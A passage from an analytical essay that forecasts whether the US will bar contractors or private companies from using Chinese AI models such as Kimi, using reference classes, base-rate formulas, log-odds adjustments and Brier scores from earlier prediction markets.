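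Supporters of restrictions do not all want the same measure. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, proposed extending the existing federal limits on DeepSeek to other Chinese models and forbidding government contractors to use them. He argued that this would also create demand for American alternatives. The proposal would be fairly easy to enforce, because a contractor that lies about which model it uses risks losing government business.

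Opponents organised quickly that month, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and reports suggested the administration might ban Chinese models. The Little Tech Association, a new group of startups, wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 founders and companies, according to Li. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* counts nearly 200 startups and names the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton among the signatories. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they argued would raise costs and hand the market to a few large American companies without stopping the models from spreading. One member, Suhail Doshi of the startup Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die".

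The two arguments are compatible because a ban could raise costs for those who obey it even if others ignore it. An American startup with investors and business customers would probably comply and pay more, while a criminal group or a company abroad would keep its copy. A ban could therefore reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese models, but it would do little to keep a model with dangerous hacking abilities away from attackers. The chairmen raise both concerns, and the objection about enforcement is much stronger against the concern about attackers.

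Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is probably true of a ban on possession, but a ban on commercial use would need only a few large distributors and customers to comply, as Apple and Google did when they removed TikTok from their app stores.

The opposition also extends beyond startups. OpenAI signed the industry letter of 24 July, and its president, Greg Brockman, did not support a ban, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). The Next Web, however, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that pushed hardest for curbs. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across many industries,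 according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

A White House official told reporters that nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban. But Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that parts of the administration had tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open-source models before, and that Kimi's success revived the effort. Both accounts can be true, because officials can reject a blanket ban and still want a narrower rule with a similar effect. The dispute makes a ban on all private use less likely, but it is little evidence against limits on government contractors, and even the founders asked for targeted measures, which they called a "scalpel".

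### Dependence between governments

The Huawei and TikTok counts are weaker evidence than the number of countries suggests. Many of the states that restricted Huawei were responding to one American campaign. According to Christie and colleagues, new countries restricted the company practically every month in the last year of Trump's first term, while American officials pressed other governments to reject it. In August 2020 the US government also started a "Clean Network" programme to counter what it saw as Chinese threats to data and security.

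A simple formula shows how much this matters:

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of governments and *ρ* is the correlation between any two governments' decisions. If *ρ* is 0, the decisions are independent, and if it is 1, every government does the same thing. The table applies the formula to the 29 states that had restricted or avoided Huawei by 2021, nine of which (31%) later barred TikTok from official devices.

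| Assumed correlation | Effective number of cases | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 17% to 49% |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 10% to 65% |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 6% to 78% |

Even a modest correlation makes the interval much wider. Adding countries barely narrows it, because the effective number of independent decisions can never exceed 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.3, thirty governments' decisions about device bans provide about as much information as three unrelated decisions, and a hundred governments' decisions would provide only slightly more.

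The correlations in the table are assumptions. Measuring the real correlations would require many waves of restrictions, and so far there have been only about three, against Huawei, TikTok and DeepSeek. The formula also treats every pair of governments alike, although Australia probably pays more attention to Britain's decisions than to Bolivia's.

If several of a government's allies restrict a model within a month, a forecaster should raise the probability that the government and its remaining allies will do the same. Forecasts that treat these governments' decisions as independent will be too confident about the total number of bans, even if the probability for each government is reasonable.

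Decisions by the same government are also related. Australia and Canada have each acted against Huawei, Kaspersky, TikTok and DeepSeek. Of the 11 states in the 70-state sample that had barred TikTok from official devices, two (18%) later barred DeepSeek from at least some official devices. Of the other 59, two (3%) did so, the Czech Republic and South Korea. These numbers are very small and the list of DeepSeek bans may be incomplete, but they suggest that a government's record is at least as useful for forecasting as the type of product.

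### Whether the rate is changing

Older cases are less useful if governments now restrict foreign technology more readily, and the use of the American supply-chain Act of 2018 gives some reason to think they do. In the five years before the contract clauses took effect in late 2023, officials issued no public order under the Act. In the next three years they issued three against foreign companies, two concerning Acronis and one concerning DeepSeek. If orders were equally likely throughout the eight years, the chance of three independent orders all falling in the last three would be (3/8)³, or about 5%. The two Acronis orders are related, so the evidence is weaker than that. Still, the Act's first years are a poor guide to how often officials will use it now.

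Other rates have not clearly risen. Few EU states have added restrictions on Huawei since June 2023. At least four of the 70 sample states have imposed a device ban on DeepSeek, compared with 11 for TikTok.

One way to allow for change is to give older cases less weight. With a half-life of four years, a warning from four years ago counts half as much as one from today, and one from eight years ago counts a quarter as much. The table applies this weighting to the nine American cases used earlier to estimate waiting times. It shows the share that led to a broad restriction within two years of the first warning.

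| American cases included | Equal weights | Four-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 44% | 53% |
| The seven with warnings at least two years old | 29% | 22% |

The rate appears to rise across all nine cases, but the trend reverses without the two most recent, DeepSeek and Acronis. The warnings about these two are less than two years old, and they are in the list only because restrictions have already followed. For a company first warned in 2025 and not yet restricted, the outcome would still be undecided. The nine cases were hand-picked, so neither row is a usable base rate, but any count that favours recent cases can be misleading in the same way.

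A forecaster should count only warnings whose two-year window has closed. Older cases should count almost fully as evidence of which products governments single out, because governments' motives have changed little since 2012. They should count much less as evidence of delay if the government has since gained a faster legal power. For example, the United States took seven years to ban Kaspersky's sales, but the procedure it used did not exist for almost four of those years.

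### A reference class for each level of restriction

No single class suits every question about an AI model. The table gives the most useful one for each binding level:

| Level | Hosted service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Device ban | Device bans on TikTok and DeepSeek, divided by the government's own record | The same cases, but only if the rule also covers local copies |
| 3. Procurement exclusion | Federal purchasing bans on Kaspersky, Huawei, Acronis and DeepSeek, or their equivalents elsewhere | The same cases, with more time for removal |
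| 4. Removal from app stores or suspended downloads | Data-protection orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek | No close precedent |
| 5. Bar on new sales | The American ban on Kaspersky's sales | The same ban for products built on the model, and Huawei for critical infrastructure |
| 6. Forced divestiture | TikTok and Grindr, if the developer owns a local business | Hardly applicable |
| 7. Nationwide block | TikTok blocks over foreign control, with blocks over content in a separate class | No close precedent, because a block leaves existing copies working |

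The form of the model matters least in procurement exclusions, because the government is the customer and can refuse a product whether the model runs in Hangzhou or in Virginia. The order against DeepSeek covers both forms and is the closest case for Kimi or Qwen. But it is only one case, and the wider reference class should include the suppliers that officials warned about and never excluded.

For private use, the Kaspersky sales ban is a better precedent than Huawei for restricting a product that an American company builds on a Chinese model and sells, because both cases involve software and the Commerce Department could use the same power. Huawei is the better precedent for a rule that covers power companies or banks, since regulators already supervise those firms and can order them to remove a supplier.

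Some questions have no close precedent, such as whether a government will make it illegal for an ordinary company to run a downloaded model. For these, a forecaster can start from how long governments have gone without acting. Chinese open-weight models became widely known in January 2025, and none of the governments in the AI count had imposed such a ban by late November 2026. Because that record is short, it gives only a loose upper limit on the probability of a ban. The difficulty of enforcement and the opposition of American businesses are reasons for a lower estimate, but the chairmen's argument for acting before a technology spreads is a reason to keep it above zero.

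## Turning the record into probabilities: a worked forecast

A company that uses Kimi on a federal contract could be barred from doing so by a purchasing order like the one against DeepSeek. A company that uses it only for private customers would be barred only if the US government restricted private business too. A forecaster needs a separate question for each risk and has to word both carefully, because unclear wording lost some bettors money on the American TikTok ban.

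### What counted as a TikTok ban

A prediction market lets people bet on whether an event will happen. A "yes" share pays $1 if it does, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. By 21 January 2025, users of one such market, Polymarket, had bet almost $120 million on whether the United States would ban TikTok before May, according to DL News. "Yes" shares paid out if the app was "banned for download and/or use by the majority of Americans", as quoted in cryptonewz's *Polymarket Faces Backlash Over TikTok Ban Prediction Market Resolution*. TikTok shut down on 18 January and returned the next day, and the "yes" bettors won.

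Some of the losers objected that Trump had delayed the ban. Others replied that the law had still taken effect on 19 January. The wording favoured "yes", because Apple and Google stopped new downloads for nearly four weeks and the contract did not also require people to lose use of the app. Someone could therefore correctly predict that nearly all American users would keep TikTok and still lose the bet.

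Polymarket's next contract had a more detailed rule, reproduced by Struct, a website that tracks prediction markets. It resolved to "yes" if a ban became "legally enforceable for any amount of time" between 22 January and 30 April 2025, even if nobody enforced it, and to "no" if a sale brought TikTok into compliance. This settled the earlier dispute, but it depended on the assumption that Trump's order had made the law temporarily unenforceable, and some legal scholars doubt that a president can suspend a statute at all.

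Other platforms asked different questions about the same events. Metaculus, where people forecast without betting money, resolved "US TikTok ban or forced sale?" as "yes", so a sale counted as "yes" there but as "no" on Polymarket. Manifold's *At EOY 2025, will ByteDance own the American version of TikTok?* avoided the word "banned" as too vague and asked only about ownership at the end of 2025. It resolved "yes" on 5 January 2026, 17 days before the sale closed.

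Such disputes also arise over questions unrelated to technology bans. The law firm Steptoe describes one on the prediction market Kalshi over whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" at the Super Bowl.

### Two questions with exact rules

A loosely worded question about contractors and Chinese models would already have the answer "yes", because the defence law of December 2025 bars "covered AI" from work on defence and intelligence contracts. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) explains that the term includes AI from any company based in China, so the ban covers Kimi without naming it. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

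The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for many agencies, has also written an AI clause. The March 2026 draft banned foreign AI outright in work on GSA contracts, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. In June the agency replaced the ban with criteria such as whether an adversary government controls the developer, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, but not when a contractor uses a model only on its internal systems, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A consultancy could therefore still use Kimi internally while working for a civilian agency.

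The two questions below exclude these existing rules:

| | Contractors | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the US bar contractors of civilian agencies from using Kimi in contract work? | Will the US forbid private companies in general to use a Chinese open-weight model? |
| Window | Published from 6 December 2026 to 31 December 2027 | The same |
| Needed for "yes" | A federal law, order or contract rule that names Kimi or Moonshot and covers civilian agencies' contractors generally | A federal law, order or regulation that makes it illegal for companies in any sector to run at least one such model, including copies they already have |
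| Not enough | General rules on Chinese AI, rules for a single agency, official advice | Limits on contractors or critical infrastructure, bans on new sales only, disclosure rules, Entity List entries, state laws |
| Later reversal | Does not change a "yes" | Does not change a "yes" |
| Evidence | The Federal Register, the government's contracting website SAM.gov, or the text of the law | The same |

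The first question is about Kimi because the government has already restricted DeepSeek and has put Alibaba, which makes Qwen, on a Pentagon list. An order against Kimi like the one against DeepSeek would count, since the contract clauses under the 2018 supply-chain Act extend such orders to contractors.

The forecast question should explicitly exclude the Entity List, because news reports often mistake a listing for a ban on use. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), for example, describes a listing as a step that would block American access to a laboratory's technology. The question should also avoid phrases such as "de facto ban". One Manifold question about national AI bans excludes limits on government agencies unless they amount to "a de facto ban on the technology", so whoever settles it has to decide what that means.

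### From a count to a probability

The simplest estimate divides the number of cases with the outcome, *k*, by the number of cases, *n*. With small counts this can give 0% or 100%, which is far too confident. A common correction adds half a case to each side:

rate = (*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

Six of 70 states had fully banned Huawei from 5G by October 2021. Adding 0.5 to the number of bans and 1 to the number of states gives 6.5/71, or about 9%, close to the raw 8.6%. For an outcome that never occurred in seven cases, the same adjustment gives 0.5/8, or about 6%, instead of zero.

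A share of cases doesn't indicate how much of the risk falls before a deadline. For that, the forecaster can use a hazard rate, *λ*, and the time left in years, *T*:

P = 1 − exp(−*λT*)

The exponential is the chance that nothing happens during the period if the hazard rate stays constant. At a rate of 0.28 per year, the chance of an event is 24% in one year and 57% in three. Multiplying the rate by the time would give 84% for three years and more than 100% for four. The window for the two questions is 391 days, so *T* is 1.07 years.

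The last formula adjusts the result for current facts. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If a forecaster would expect to see a certain fact twice as often before a ban as when no ban follows, that fact doubles the odds. Multiplying odds is the same as adding logarithms:

adjusted log-odds = ln(P / (1 − P)) + ln(factor 1) + ln(factor 2) + …

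Working in log-odds keeps the answer between 0% and 100% and makes the forecaster state how strong each piece of news is. The factors are still judgements, and two pieces of news with the same cause should count only once.

### Contractors and Kimi

We made the two forecasts below to illustrate the method, and they are not published estimates. Readers who disagree with an input can replace it and recalculate.

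Three reference classes are plausible for the first question:

| Reference class | Record | Rate per year | Chance by the deadline | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twelve suppliers used earlier to estimate waiting times | 5 restrictions in the first two years after a warning, over 218 months of waiting | 0.28 | 26% | 20% |
| Chinese AI developers that US officials had named as a concern | 1 restriction (DeepSeek) over 65 months of waiting | 0.18 | 18% | 40% |
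| Orders under the 2018 supply-chain Act | 2 foreign suppliers in 36 months, with Moonshot as one of ten equally likely targets | 0.07 | 7% | 40% |

The first class gets the least weight because most of its restricted cases came from a list of famous bans and some of the restrictions affected private sales rather than government work. The second class consists of DeepSeek, which waited 21 months; Zhipu, at 23 months so far; and Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, at about seven months each. It closely resembles the question but contains only one event. The third class starts from how often officials use a legal power, which avoids selecting famous cases, but the figure of ten possible targets is a guess.

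The weighted average is 15%. All three rates are based on when restrictions became public, so they already account for orders that stay secret for months.

Washington's current interest in procurement limits then doubles the odds. The House chairmen and Senator Cotton want Chinese models out of federal contract work, and in July officials were considering procurement limits as an alternative to an outright ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) also lists procurement bans among Washington's preferred tools.

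Three other facts together reduce the odds by a quarter, multiplying them by 0.75. After the DeepSeek order, China's commerce ministry said it would take "all necessary measures" against actions that caused substantive harm (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). The administration has already held back Entity List entries to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. The existing general rules also make an order naming Moonshot less necessary.

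| Step | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the three classes | −1.73 | 15% |
| Pressure for limits on contractors (factor 2) | +0.69 | |
| Trade relations and existing rules (factor 0.75) | −0.29 | |
| Result | −1.33 | 21% |

The forecast is therefore 21% that such a ban becomes public by the end of 2027. A forecast that a ban will be *in force* on that date must also account for early reversal. One of the five American limits on government purchases and devices was reversed, so the small-count formula gives a 25% chance of reversal. But that reversal took more than three years, and a ban adopted during the window would be about six months old on average by the end of 2027. A 5% chance is more reasonable, which lowers the forecast to 20% (0.21 × 0.95).

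The forecast should fall as time passes without a ban. A 21% chance over 391 days corresponds to a rate of 0.22 per year, so if there is no ban by the end of June 2027 and no other news, the chance for the remaining six months would be about 10%.

### Private companies in general

No American precedent closely matches the second question. Eight of the thirteen prominent American measures counted earlier limited the private market, and none of them made it illegal for companies in general to keep using what they already had. There are two indirect ways to estimate a rate.

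One estimate comes from the seven governments that restricted DeepSeek. None of them made it illegal for private companies to run a downloaded model, which gives 0.5/8, or 6.3%. This is probably too high, because those governments have had longer to act than the 13 months in the window.

The other starts from the Commerce Department's power over foreign-linked technology. The department issued its rules in January 2021 and has since used them against one supplier in the count, Kaspersky. The calculation has three steps:

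1. One prohibition in 5.9 years is a rate of 0.17 per year, which gives a 17% chance of another by the deadline.
2. Suppose there is an even chance that the next prohibition would target a Chinese open-weight model. That leaves 8.3%.
3. None of the eight private-market measures banned continued use, so the chance that this one would is 0.5/9, or 5.6%. That leaves about 0.5%.

With equal weights, the two estimates average 3.4%.

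Current facts mostly lower this figure. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials were considering a disclosure rule in November that would be a milder alternative to new restrictions, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Startups and large AI companies oppose a ban, and even the House chairmen have not asked for one. I therefore multiply the odds by 0.4.

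A sudden change is also possible. If someone used a Chinese model in a serious attack on American infrastructure, a general ban could become much more popular. Cooper (2026), in *CNBC*, also relayed a July report that the government wanted to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI. A factor of 1.5 allows for the risk of a sudden change. The log-odds go from −3.36 to −3.87, and the forecast is about 2%.

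A reversal would matter much more for a general ban than for contractors. Five of the eight private-market measures were reversed, which gives a rate of 61% by the small-count formula, and the courts that blocked American bans did so within seven months. If the chance of a reversal before the deadline is 40%, the probability that a general ban is in force on 31 December 2027 is about 1%.

### How much each input matters

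The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| Change | Contractors | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 2.0% |
| Use only the twelve earlier suppliers | 34% | |
| Use only Chinese AI developers | 25% | |
| Use only orders under the 2018 Act | 10% | |
| Assume five possible targets under the Act instead of ten | 24% | |
| Ignore the pressure for limits on contractors | 12% | |
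| Let that pressure triple the odds instead of doubling them | 28% | |
| Accept a general ban on Chinese models as well | 35% | |
| Use only the governments that restricted DeepSeek | | 3.8% |
| Use only the Commerce Department's power | | 0.3% |
| Make no adjustment for current facts | 15% | 3.4% |
| Accept a ban on selling products built on a Chinese model as well | | 4.5% |

The choice of reference class affects both forecasts most. Depending on the class, the first ranges from 10% to 34% and the second from 0.3% to 3.8%. More careful arithmetic would not narrow these ranges, but a count that started from official warnings could.

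The 35% for a contractor question that accepts general rules draws partly on the annual defence laws. At least three of the nine signed from December 2017 to December 2025 included a purchasing ban on foreign technology that reached civilian agencies, covering Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE, and Chinese drones. The small-count formula therefore gives a 35% chance that one more law would include such a ban. If half of such bans would now cover Chinese AI, this route has a 17.5% chance of producing one. The other route has a separate 21% chance, so the chance of a ban from at least one of them is 1 − 0.79 × 0.825, or about 35%. This matches the formula's 35% only by coincidence.

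This may still be too low, because a second defence law could pass before the deadline and the GSA plans to turn its clause into a formal regulation. The agency issued the clause before starting that process so that it could use the clause immediately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A contractor deciding whether to build on Kimi should use the broader figure, because a general ban would affect its work just as much as one that named Moonshot.

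### How earlier forecasts turned out

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Two questions from the platforms have a usable price. In will_aldred (2024), in *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute*, 48 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of such a restriction before 2025 at 1%, and it did not happen. Manifold's *Will TikTok be banned in the US by the end of 2025?* stood at 42% while traders were arguing about whether a president could simply decline to enforce the law. How well the second forecast did depends on what counts as a ban:

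| Forecast | *p* | *o* | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Chinese developers' cloud access | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| TikTok ban, if the law taking effect is enough | 0.42 | 1 | 0.336 |
| TikTok ban, if users must lose access for good | 0.42 | 0 | 0.176 |

The Brier score for the two questions is 0.168 on the first reading of "banned" and 0.088 on the second. Both are better than 0.25, but the choice of reading nearly doubles the score. The 1% also seems to be the forecasters' final figure, and it is much easier to predict that nothing will happen when the year is almost over. Accrue's *Will TikTok be banned by March 31?* showed a "yes" price of zero for Polymarket's last TikTok contract, but this means little for the same reason. Few people were still betting on the subject by then, and Struct records only 222 traders and $41,000 in volume for that contract.

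In early 2025, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought an American consumer ban on DeepSeek's app was "highly likely", according to Slashdot's *DeepSeek's AI App Will 'Highly Likely' Get Banned in the US*. They gave no date or numerical probability. If they meant an 80% chance by November 2026, their squared error was 0.64, because the government had restricted only its own use by then. The analysts recognized that the government might block the app and still let developers run the model themselves. A Polymarket contract on whether most Americans would lose access to DeepSeek's models by the end of March 2025 attracted 918 traders and $547,000, according to Struct, but no such ban took effect.

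In the closest open prediction market, on Manifold, traders gave a 52% chance that the US government would restrict another American model before the new year, as it had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The market's criteria specify which binding actions count, as do the criteria for the two questions here. But the traders' estimate is weak evidence about Chinese models, because controlling exports of an American model takes different powers from banning the use of a foreign one.

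A low Brier score can also mislead when bans are rare. A forecaster who gave each of the 70 states a 9% chance of fully banning Huawei would have scored 0.078. One who gave every state a 0% chance would have scored 0.086, almost as good, despite being certain and wrong about six countries. The fair comparison is with a forecaster who quotes the base rate for every state.

### Whether so few cases can support numbers

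In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Bans on foreign technology look like uncertainty, because the cases are few and a handful of politicians decided many of them. Counting earlier statutes would not have led anyone to expect Trump to suspend the TikTok law on his first day in office. On this view, the 21% is an opinion that looks like a measurement, and the decimal places in the workings make it more persuasive without making it more accurate.

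Much of this is right. The 21% depends on weights and factors that another careful forecaster would set differently, and it is no more reliable than the range of 10% to 35% in the sensitivity table. But a company still has to decide what to do, and a rough number is often enough. Suppose preparing a substitute for Kimi would cost a company $50,000, and being caught without one would cost $1 million. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a ban is above 5%. All the figures in the contractor column are above 5%, and all those in the private column are below it.

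Forecasters who refuse to give numbers are still making a judgement, and it is harder to check. The Jefferies analysts were estimating a probability too, but readers had to guess what it was and what period it covered.

The markets' record is too thin to show whether forecasters can predict such bans, because two usable prices are not enough to establish that anyone is well calibrated. The largest TikTok market ended in an argument about wording, so it is weak evidence of how well traders understood the politics.

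A slightly better test uses the country counts to predict whether each of the 70 states would bar TikTok from official devices, based only on the other 69. Using the overall rate among those 69 gives a Brier score of 0.136. Using separate rates for states that had restricted or avoided Huawei and states that had not gives 0.124, which is 9% better. Even a small set of political decisions therefore helped somewhat to predict later ones. However, the gain is modest and may be overstated, because most of the device bans came in a single wave and the grouping of states was chosen after the outcomes were known.

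A proper test needs forecasts made in advance. It would take roughly 30 resolved questions to tell whether events given a 20% chance happen 20% or 40% of the time, and more if the outcomes are related. A forecaster could start by asking the contractor question, with the same deadline, about Qwen, MiniMax and Zhipu's models as well as Kimi, and about governments such as Australia's and Canada's.
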